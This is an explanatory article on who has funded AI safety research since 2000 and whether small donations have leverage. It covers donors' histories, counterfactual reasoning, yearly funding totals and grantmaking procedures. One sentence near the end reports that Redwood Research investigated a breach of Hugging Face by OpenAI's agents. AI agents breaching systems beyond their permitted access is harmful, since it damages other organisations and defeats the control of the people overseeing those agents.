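# Technology investors' funding of AI safety research, and the argument that small donations have leverage

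## The money, the research groups and the claim about leverage

AI safety research tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Since about 2000 a small number of people who grew rich from technology companies have paid for much of the work that happens outside the AI companies themselves. One of them, the Estonian programmer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, started small. In 2007 he came across an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who predicted that machines more intelligent than people would end human civilization, and he then spent most of a year reading everything else Yudkowsky had written. About 2009 the two men talked for four hours in a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California. Afterwards, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a cheque for $5,000 to Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute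 for Artificial Intelligence. (The institute, a nonprofit, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.)

In accounting terms, $5,000 could change very little at the institute. It was about 0.8% of the institute's 2009 receipts, which were $631,794 according to the chief operating officer, who sent the figure to Holden Karnofsky (2011), co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, after he interviewed the staff. At the pay they described, the cheque would have covered Yudkowsky's salary for about three weeks, or one visiting fellow's $1,500 monthly stipend for a little over three months. The institute lost $118,803 to theft in the same year, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's analysis of its tax filings. MIRI has since grown, and $5,000 would have covered less than seven hours of its 2024 expenses, which were $6.51 million according to ProPublica's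 *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

Donors and fundraisers nonetheless argue that small gifts to this field have leverage, meaning that they do far more good than their size suggests. Many people act on some version of this argument. Longview, which advises large donors, also runs a public fund to address catastrophic risks from AI and other new technologies. The fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each.

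### Who does the research, and why donors paid for it

*Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) divides the dangers into misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which concern how governments, companies and other powerful actors will respond as the systems improve. Technical research mostly deals with misalignment. Stuart Armstrong at Oxford, for instance, studied how to confine a very capable system to answering questions and how to build an off switch that the system has no reason to disable. Policy research mostly deals with strategic questions, such as whether one country's advances in AI could destabilize nuclear deterrence.

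Four kinds of body do this work:

- Independent nonprofits, such as MIRI, which live mainly on donations.
- University groups, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded in 2012 with close to $200,000.
- AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which employ their own safety researchers and pay them out of revenue and investors' money.
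- Government institutes, the newest kind, which test advanced models at public expense. Britain set one up in 2023.

Nonprofits and university groups working on AI safety had few sources of funding in the early years. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief 2015 investigation by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), listed two established groups, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with budgets of about $1 million a year each. It also listed a couple of newer organizations and a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for others to distribute. Mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention before a much-publicized open letter that year.

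That neglect probably explains most of the missing public money. Science agencies generally ask established researchers to judge proposals, and those researchers were not interested. Karnofsky told the institute's staff in 2011 that the people best placed to judge their arguments mostly ignored them or disagreed. He added that the institute had no patents and that its few publications were in philosophy. An applicant with that record would have struggled with almost any grant panel. Taking up the subject could also hurt a researcher's standing. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), recalled that eight or ten years earlier such worries were too weird for a respectable tenured professor of computer science.

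Companies had a more ordinary reason to stay away. They pay for research they can use or sell, and the institute was wary of producing any. Its staff told Karnofsky that releasing generally useful knowledge about building AI could bring the danger closer. He suggested they could make money and prove their ability with something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software, but they disagreed.

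Donations sometimes funded safety work inside companies too. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reports that Tallinn gave the London firm Faculty cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in 2018 and about $316,000 more in 2020. Faculty's chief executive said the money helped it hire several safety experts. This is the recipient's own account, and the donation was hardly at arm's length, since Tallinn's investment company already owned almost 9% of the firm. Still, it shows that donor-funded and company-funded research can be hard to separate.

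### Three things people mean by leverage

In its narrowest sense, leverage means that a gift draws in other people's money. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses a hypothetical example in which a charity spends $5,000 on pills, and this is certain to make a government spend another $5,000 distributing them. The programme saves 1,000 lives. If the government had not paid for distribution, it would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

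A fundraiser would be tempted to divide the charity's $5,000 by 1,000 lives and advertise $5 a life. GiveWell's method subtracts what the government's money would have done anyway:

$$\frac{\$5{,}000}{1{,}000 - 250} \approx \$6.67 \text{ per life}$$

Adding up everybody's costs, as GiveWell did in 2011, gives $10 a life. So the leverage in this example is real, but it makes the charity look 1.5 times as good as the simple count does, while the fundraiser's arithmetic would make it look twice as good.

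Unlike the reader of the pill case, real donors usually don't know who caused whom to act. GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* (2011) imagines a charity that asks 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others give too, and then tells each of them that their dollar moved $50 million. Two funders can do the same to each other on a smaller scale, each structuring its gift so that the other's looks like a bargain. GiveWell concludes that a higher claimed ratio should make a donor more suspicious. A funder willing to give $9 for every $1 would quite likely have provided the last dollar anyway, in which case the small donor has only saved the large one some money.

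Tallinn has given MIRI more than $600,000 since that first cheque, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024. The first $5,000 did not cause this later giving, because Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded him before he gave anything. (Kahn traces Tallinn's concern to his early investment in the AI company DeepMind, but Tallinn himself credits Yudkowsky's blog posts.) If any donors had leverage here, they were the ones who had been paying Yudkowsky while he wrote, and he might well have written the essays anyway.

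Tallinn's involvement after the donation is better evidence, and it had more to do with his name than with his money. In an appeal for $125,000, which Kaj reposted on the web forum LessWrong, the institute quoted him as saying that the importance of its work "cannot be overestimated". Its staff also told Karnofsky that Tallinn was one of their two most impressive supporters, and Karnofsky replied that a conversation with him might push him toward changing his mind. Five years later Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (an essay with the same main title as the 2015 investigation) that Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* partly credits the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, with winning Karnofsky over.

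It is hard to say how much of this traces back to Tallinn, since Karnofsky already accepted many of the institute's premises in 2011. Any part that does is a poor guide to what ordinary donors can achieve. Tallinn has described deliberately attaching his reputation to arguments that people would not otherwise take seriously. Someone without such a reputation who gives $5,000 contributes only the money.

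People also use leverage to mean starting a field that later grows by itself, as researchers join years afterwards, paid by someone else. Tallinn described his approach in 2018 as giving seed money to capable people who wanted to reduce the risk, then giving more if they stayed and became productive. His Cambridge centre had about 20 researchers by then, though they covered climate change, nuclear war and engineered pathogens as well as AI. GiveWell considers this kind of effect plausible for new projects that governments eventually adopt, but finds it too hard to model and leaves it to judgement. A field can also grow without early donors because its subject has become important, which complicates the claim of leverage.

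The broadest meaning of leverage is a high expected benefit per dollar, where expected benefit is the chance of success multiplied by the good that success would do. It doesn't depend on anyone else giving. It is also easy to abuse, because if human survival is at stake, even a tiny chance of success gives an enormous expected benefit. Karnofsky said in 2011 that people had made this argument to him on the institute's behalf. He rejected it as "Pascal's Mugging", a name for cases where a promised payoff is so large that it outweighs every doubt about whether to believe the promise. He wanted to see basic credibility and a workable approach first, and the staff agreed with him.

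A donation can have leverage in one of these senses and not in another. A grant that pays for one excellent paper may be worth far more than it cost, even if it attracts no other money and starts no new field. A donation that someone else matches nine to one achieves nothing if the project is useless. Evidence that early gifts attracted later ones therefore does not show whether either did much good.

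### The next dollar, and what would have happened without it

A donor controls only the marginal dollar, meaning the next dollar given, and its effect can differ greatly from the average effect of the dollars before it. In 2011 the institute's average dollar paid for staff, fellows and events, but when Karnofsky asked what substantially more money would do, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it and mentioned upgrading their living and working quarters. (They did expect that a future project to build safe AI could absorb several million dollars a year.)

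The counterfactual effect of a donation is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. In the pill example, the programme saved 1,000 lives, but its counterfactual effect was 750. The calculation should also include the donor's alternatives. Founders Pledge points out that a donor who gives $20 to one charity might otherwise have given it to another, saved it or spent it on themselves.

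The counterfactual effect of a donation often shrinks through displacement, where one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same group. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, call this "funging", from "fungible". Suppose Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who supplied about $250,000 of the institute's income in the year before Karnofsky's interview, had heard about Tallinn's cheque and cut his own by $5,000. The institute's income would have been the same as if Tallinn had given nothing. Nothing suggests Thiel did this, but GiveWell has had to estimate the same effect among malaria charities. It guessed that without the Against Malaria Foundation there was about a 40% chance that the next bednet distribution would go unfunded. For a programme of preventive malaria drugs, which had fewer alternative funders, the figure was about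 70%. GiveWell calls these estimates challenging, and the data on malaria charities are far better than the data on AI safety.

The bednet comparison shows why donors care about neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem already receives relative to its size. AI risk in 2015 is a fair example. Two groups each had about $1 million a year to work on something they believed could end humanity. In 2016 Karnofsky listed high neglectedness, along with importance and tractability, as a reason for Open Philanthropy to enter the field. When a problem has few other donors, a gift is less likely to displace someone else's, and the most obviously useful work may still be unfunded.

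A problem can also be neglected because informed people looked at it and decided not to pursue it. Karnofsky had a similar worry in 2011. He accepted that AI could threaten human existence but suspected that the institute's specific work would not help.

### From a donation to a lower risk

For a gift to reduce the danger by paying for research, four things have to happen in order:

1. The donation adds to the total funding for AI safety.
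2. The funding adds researchers, or gives existing researchers more time.
3. The extra researchers or time produce useful results.
4. The results reduce the risk.

The effects of these four steps can be treated as multiplying. If each step delivers half of what the donor hoped for (an invented figure), the gift does one sixteenth of the expected good, and Tallinn's $5,000 does as much good as he hoped to get from about $310. If any step delivers nothing, the gift does no good.

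Displacement breaks the chain at the start, and the institute's early history has examples of most of the ways it can fail after that. The stolen $118,803 bought no research time. Some of the time that donors did buy went to other subjects. In 2011 Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books, and another senior figure was planning an expert panel to sort out the academic literature on topics such as nutrition. These projects may have had indirect value (the staff hoped the panel would demonstrate their competence), but they were not AI safety research. Yudkowsky had also worked on a new programming language, Flare, before deciding that it was the wrong problem to solve. That is normal in research, so paying for a researcher's time does not guarantee useful results.

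Most of the evidence about grants stops at research results, because people can count them. *SIAI* lists ten papers and talks by the institute's researchers in 2009, with titles such as "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions". Dividing the year's receipts by ten gives about $63,000 for each, but that figure has almost no bearing on whether AI became less dangerous. For that, the results would have to be correct and address a danger that arises, and the people building advanced systems would have to use them. Research output is the third of the four steps, and at the last step it can increase the danger instead of reducing it. The institute's staff held back from commercial work because they thought their discoveries might help somebody build an unsafe system sooner.

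## Who has paid for AI safety research since 2000

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about machines smarter than people as fast as possible. The first money for this came from Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had an internet business. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that such machines would probably be fatal unless somebody first worked out how to give them safe goals, and the institute became known for its work on safety instead.

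People who made their fortunes in technology have supplied most of the money since 2000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve contributors who have each given the institute at least $500,000. At least five of them have a background in cryptocurrency: three anonymous investors in Ethereum (a blockchain with its own currency), Ethereum's inventor Vitalik Buterin, and Jed McCaleb, who developed two currency exchange systems. Another contributor developed a software library for compressing video.

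### Peter Thiel and the early donors

Thiel made money when eBay bought PayPal in 2002, and far more from an early investment in Facebook. In 2007 he gave the institute $125,000. Robert Zahra, who is less well remembered, gave nearly as much that year, $123,000, and Brian Cartmell, an internet entrepreneur, gave $75,000. The three gifts total $323,000, equal to about half of the institute's receipts in 2009.

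Thiel believed that technological progress had slowed badly, and he wanted more of it. He was also funding research on ageing and plans for floating cities, and a group that expected superhuman machines fitted in well with those projects. His foundation eventually gave the institute about $1.6 million. He has since mocked the same circle for becoming pessimistic about technology. He and the institute seem to have wanted different things for much of the time he funded it, which mattered little while the sums were small and the research was mostly theory.

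### Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk

Tallinn's fortune began with Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for about $2.6 billion, and grew through cryptocurrency and investments in start-ups. Unlike Thiel, he became interested in AI safety because the argument that AI could be dangerous had convinced him.

Since 2019 he has given much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grant rounds and has no large endowment of its own. The fund had given about $53 million to AI safety projects by the end of 2023, including about $30 million that year. Its 2023 recipients included Redwood Research, which does technical safety research, and the Center for the Governance of AI, which works on policy. The median grant was $100,000, enough to hire perhaps one person.

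One estimate from that period put Tallinn's wealth at about $900 million. If that is roughly right, the $51 million of grants he funded in 2024 were almost 6% of his wealth. Few of the donors below give away their money this quickly.

Musk made his first fortune from the sale of two internet companies, Zip2 and PayPal, and a much larger one from Tesla and SpaceX. In the summer of 2014 he read *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about how advanced AI could escape human control, and wrote on Twitter that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A few months later he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which distributed it as research grants. He then helped start OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars while it was still purely a nonprofit.

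Musk's later philanthropy has mostly gone to other causes. According to the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos, in *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), the Musk Foundation gave away almost $400 million in 2025, more than $310 million of it to another of his nonprofits, which runs a school in Texas. The other recipients in the article are a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants later) and two organizations in Memphis, where Musk's AI company has a data centre. The foundation held about $16 billion at the end of the year. Musk's $10 million gift mattered in 2015 because hardly anyone else was funding AI safety, but it would be a poor guide to what he spends on it now.

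### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the project management software company Asana. His wife, Cari Tuna, was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal until 2011, when she left to work on giving their money away. According to Forbes India, she spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts, many of whom advised her to fund causes she felt passionate about. She thought this was bad advice because wealthy, healthy donors who followed their passions would overlook people with much worse problems than their own.

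Tuna and Moskovitz chose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether philanthropy could make real progress), the same tests that Karnofsky applied to AI in 2016. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds the money, and Coefficient Giving recommends nearly all of the grants. Tuna has also given a reason for funding AI safety that doesn't depend on a forecast of catastrophe. She told an audience at Stanford in 2026 that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful and no comparable incentives to make it safe, Observer reported in July.

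The couple's first AI grant was about $1 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and in 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of its $2.8 billion in grants. The average AI grant was $1.67 million and the median was $257,000, so a few large grants made up much of the total. Recipients included MIRI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

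The largest commitments are recent. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant that supports Redwood Research. In July 2026 Coefficient committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. This is Coefficient's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far and, if paid in full, will equal almost half of everything Open Philanthropy gave to the field up to 2023.

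Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are unlikely to run out of money soon. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with about $10 billion more already in Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. They gave away more than $600 million across all causes in the 2025 fiscal year, about 3% of that combined total. They have said they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as fast as they can, but it keeps growing.

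### Vitalik Buterin's tokens

Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute in May 2021 was worth about $665 million at the market price, more than anything Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety. The gift was in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent Buterin about half of all the tokens without asking him, as a publicity stunt. After the price rose sharply, he gave one large block of the tokens to a Covid relief fund for India and another to the institute.

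That price came from trades that were tiny next to the size of the gift. A person with a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens could sell them at roughly the quoted price, but an institute selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth would soon run out of willing buyers and push the price down. A later tally of AI safety funding rounded the gift to $600 million and assumed that the institute could get $300 million out of it. The $300 million is a guess, but it shows how unreliable the $665 million figure is as a measure of what the institute could raise by selling the tokens.

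Even the money that the institute did realise reached researchers slowly. The same tally included $30 million for 2024, on the assumption that the institute would spend the $300 million over ten years. The grants it announced for that year came to about $5 million, less than 1% of the gift's value on paper, though this leaves out the institute's spending on its own advocacy. The gap is not necessarily a failing, because an institute that expects to need money for decades has good reason to spend slowly. But anyone who heard about a $665 million gift in 2021 and concluded that the field no longer needed donations would have been badly wrong.

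In the same month, Buterin made a smaller, simpler gift to MIRI of about $4.4 million in Ethereum's own currency, and one of the anonymous investors gave it about $15.6 million in another cryptocurrency. Together, the gifts provided several years of financial security for a group that had once operated on well under $1 million a year.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, told him about "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate the income. Bankman-Fried went into trading, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and was worth more than $20 billion on paper before he turned 30.

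His foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by September its commitments had passed $160 million. Much of this went to other causes, such as preventing pandemics. AI safety projects had received about $20 million by June and about $32 million by August.

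At that pace, the fund would have given more than $60 million to AI safety in a full year, compared with about $46 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. The fund was on course to become the field's largest donor, after barely being active in it a year earlier.

In early November a news report raised doubts about the finances of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and FTX customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The exchange could not pay them because the trading firm had been using their money. The Future Fund's staff resigned together on November 10, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

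Recipients could lose money in two ways. Some had been promised money but not paid. This was an immediate problem for small groups that had already hired people and for researchers who had left jobs, and they could do little except join the other creditors. Others had been paid but might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before it filed, and sometimes gifts made up to two years before. The Future Fund made almost all its payments within those two years.

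In December FTX's new managers invited recipients to return their gifts voluntarily and reserved the right to sue those who did not. The responses differed a good deal:

- The Alignment Research Center, which does technical safety research, said it would return its $1.25 million grant, on the ground that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.
- The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. In 2023 FTX's lawyers asked the court for power to demand its records, saying that it had refused to account for the money.
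- Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organizations, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX's foundation and related companies in 2022.

A recipient that had already spent its grant was in the worst position, because it would have to repay it with another donor's money. FTX's collapse could therefore cost the field more than the Future Fund's own grants. Groups also used staff time, paid lawyers, and had to hold back cash in case of a claim.

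The remaining donors replaced part of the lost funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, and a smaller organization, Nonlinear, offered emergency money. At the same time, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how much it had to raise its standards. It now had more applicants, and less money was available in total to fund them.

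Tallinn's fund shows the clearest increase. It gave AI safety roughly $23 million from 2019 to 2022, or a little under $6 million a year, and then $30 million in 2023. The increase of about $24 million over its earlier annual average equals more than a third of what the Future Fund would have given in a year. Some of the increase would probably have happened even without FTX's bankruptcy, because interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in the same month.

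### Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and newer sources

Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and has since become an influential voice on AI and national security. He and his wife Wendy, who has led much of the family's philanthropy, are at least as interested in using AI for science as in its dangers. Their AI2050 programme pays fellows to do AI research that benefits society but is hard to fund. Schmidt Sciences, which they created in 2024, later announced a $10 million programme for the science of AI safety.

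The Schmidts are awkward to classify because Schmidt Sciences also pays for work that makes AI more capable. A count of "AI philanthropy" that included its whole portfolio would greatly overstate how much safety research they fund, so the $10 million is the better figure to use.

Two less familiar organizations now direct more money than this. Longview directed over $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025, most of it by advising people who give at least $1 million a year. Its public fund received $1.5 million from small donors that year. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 to a portfolio that includes preventing the misuse of AI and getting AI systems to cooperate with each other. Both were active well before ChatGPT was released. The recent growth in funding has come largely from donors and advisers who were already in the field. Until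 the OpenAI Foundation started to give on a large scale, there was little sign of large new donations from people persuaded by the recent progress in AI.

### Yearly totals and the largest donor's share

No organization keeps an official total, and the available estimates measure different things. The figures from 2023 onwards are sums of what individual funders gave or planned to give.

| Year | Estimated total | What it counts |
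|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | Spending by groups that worked explicitly on AI safety, technical and policy |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Grants on AI risk by donors linked to effective altruism |
| 2023 | About $90 million | AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy ($46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million), the US National Science Foundation ($10 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4 million) |
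| 2024 | About $111 million | The same four, plus grants by OpenAI, a fund set up by several AI companies, the Future of Life Institute and some smaller sources |
| 2025 | About $150 million, plus Coefficient Giving | Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and two smaller funds |
| 2026 | $350–530 million, plus Coefficient Giving | Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and five smaller funds, from figures and plans as of July; leaves out the OpenAI Foundation |

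The range for 2026 is wide because of Longview. Its running total for AI risk rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The lower figure in the table counts only the first half, while the upper figure is based on doubling the increase to $354 million for the full year. Large grants come at irregular times, so the second half could easily be very different from the first.

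The rows for 2025 and 2026 also count some money twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, an online platform where individuals choose projects, and both are in the 2026 total. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that planned to give about $20 million in its first round, gets its money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. These overlaps probably have little effect on the overall pattern, but they all increase the total.

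The table leaves out some spending by companies, governments and universities, which lowers its total. One estimate for 2023 put safety spending at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, at $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the number of safety researchers by their salaries, then doubled the result to cover computers, offices and other costs. In the same year, Britain's government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. A lot of ordinary university research on making AI systems reliable is also relevant, but how much of it to count is largely a matter of taste.

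In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of the estimated $111.2 million, or 57%. This share is probably too high, because the estimate includes only $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whereas Tallinn says his donations funded $51 million of grants that year. Using his figure instead raises the total to $149 million and lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 43%. Some of Tallinn's grants went to other causes, so the true share should be between 43% and 57%.

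Coefficient's share for 2025 is harder to estimate because it doesn't publish all of its grants. It gave away around $1 billion that year. If 12% went to AI safety, as in the years up to 2023, that would be $120 million, or 44% of the combined total. If that proportion had grown to a fifth, which seems entirely possible, Coefficient's share would be 57% again. So the arrival of other large donors may not have made the field much less dependent on one couple. For 2026, Coefficient planned to more than double its AI safety grants, while Longview and Macroscopic were growing even faster.

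Small donors account for very little of these totals. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, gave perhaps $1 million a year to AI safety, according to a rough estimate based on their 2021 donations. That is less than 1% of the 2024 total.

### The money from OpenAI and Anthropic

Much larger sums may now be coming from AI companies and their owners. The main potential source is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the foundation with a 26% stake, and at the end of that year it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

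Until recently, the OpenAI Foundation gave away very little. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts its 2024 grants at about $7.6 million, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for safety research at Berkeley. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, nearly all of it to community nonprofits. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year. It had already committed $25 billion in October 2025, but WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* notes that this earlier commitment had no time frame.

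By early December the OpenAI Foundation had approved the full $1 billion and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a New York Times report. That is fast for a foundation still hiring its senior staff in the spring.

However, only part of the $1 billion is for safety. The foundation is spending more than $125 million on health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and has announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Safety falls under a programme called AI resilience, which also covers children's use of AI and preparation for biological threats, including natural ones. Even a full breakdown by programme would therefore overstate what goes to AI safety research.

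In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) first discusses using the fund to help workers harmed by AI. It describes safety research mainly as work the company already does internally, because that research has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund could still make grants to outside safety groups, but the announcement doesn't promise any.

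The second part belongs to employees. About half of the staff have pledged shares to charity, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give and one for each that newer employees give. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. This part probably matters most for AI safety, because TechCrunch's interviews suggested that the money would probably go to effective altruist and AI safety organizations (UA.News, *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*).

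The third part is a pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their shares in the company. It is the largest of the three and the least certain. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, the timing or the recipients.

Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The Anthropic figures below use the November 23 closing price of $87.64, so they differ a little from estimates made on other days.

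| Source | Pledged | Transferred | Paid to recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion with no deadline; at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026 | The foundation already owns about $167 billion in shares and rights | Several hundred million dollars by December 2026 |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of the company, about $74 billion | All of it, but to an entity that Anthropic wholly owns | No timetable announced |
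| Anthropic's employees | About $21 billion, plus $49 billion in matching shares | Most staff cannot sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 | Total unknown |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares, about $118 billion | Nothing binding; lock-up of up to a year | Recipients undecided |

Some of the transfers secure less for charity than they appear to. No independent charity controls the shares held by Anthropic's fund, because the company owns the fund. Employees who move shares into a donor-advised fund cannot take them back, but the law sets no deadline for the fund to give anything to a working charity.

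The amounts also change with the share price. TechCrunch valued the company fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares at $156 billion when the stock traded at about $95, and by November 23 the same shares were worth about $144 billion. That $12 billion drop is more than a hundred times what all the donors in the table gave to AI safety in 2024.

Donors outside the companies are planning for growth anyway. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, although Stan notes that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Berger also said he doesn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. Most of the new money will surely go to global health, medicine and other causes, but AI safety research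 is still so small a field that a minor share would greatly increase its funding. For example, 1% of what Anthropic's employees have pledged, before any matching, would be about $210 million, nearly twice the field's estimated total for 2024.

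## How donors decide which groups get the money

Large donors mostly let other people choose which groups get their money. Moskovitz and Tuna employ a professional staff, Tallinn relies on a changing panel of outsiders, and some smaller funds let one person spend a budget more or less as they like. These methods tend to miss different things, so a group's chances of funding depend partly on which donors it approaches.

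### Staffed foundations and hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving has about 180 staff, and roughly 30 of them work on choosing AI safety grants. They find most recipients through their own research, but the foundation also accepts some applications. It decides on funding for training programmes and events within three months, and on support for people moving into the field within six weeks.

Its main AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025, or about six for each of those 30 people. That leaves time to get to know a group properly, but staff time can still run out before the money does, and a promising group can miss out because nobody had time to look at it. In September 2023, when the foundation planned to give away $700 million that year across all its causes, only one of its grantmakers, Ajeya Cotra, worked mainly on technical AI safety. She said its AI teams were understaffed and could not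 evaluate every plausible grant.

Karnofsky set out the foundation's general approach in a 2016 essay, "Hits-based Giving". He argued that a philanthropist, like a venture investor, should accept many failures in exchange for a few enormous successes. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, an heiress who paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

Suppose a foundation makes ten grants of $1 million. Each has a 10% chance of doing $50 million worth of good, and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is:

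$$10 \times 0.10 \times \$50\text{ million} = \$50\text{ million}$$

A more cautious foundation spends the same $10 million on ten projects that are each certain to do $2 million worth of good, for a total of $20 million. The risky grants do two and a half times as much good on average, even though about nine in ten of them fail.

The staff have to guess the 10% chance of success, and they could be wrong. If the true chance is 3%, the expected benefit falls to $15 million and the cautious foundation does better. Ten grants are too few to reveal the mistake, because all ten would fail about 35% of the time if the true chance were 10% and about 74% of the time if it were 3%.

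Over 184 grants, the difference should be much clearer: about 18 successes at 10%, compared with five or six at 3%. But this assumes that the foundation can recognize a success. A venture investor sees what later investors will pay for the same shares, and eventually the company is sold, goes public or closes. Donors have no share price or exit to judge by. For example, Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, investigated the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as Stan reports. The work was useful, but nobody can say what it was worth in dollars or how much would have gone wrong without it.

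Nonprofits have no share price, so the closest equivalent to a rising one is a grant from another donor. Such a grant is poor evidence that the nonprofit is doing well if the other donor simply trusted Coefficient's judgement. A start-up eventually needs customers, but a nonprofit that achieves little can survive for years if its main donor stays satisfied.

### How the S-process works

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an allocation procedure called the S-process. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it together, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for "simulation", because the evaluators and the funder can try out different inputs and see who would get the money. The version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes works roughly like this:

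1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve usually falls as the group gets more money, and reaches zero when it could not use any more.
2. The evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar.
4. A program goes round the evaluators in turn. At each turn it assigns a little money to the group where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do most good.
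5. The funder looks at the result and makes the final decision.

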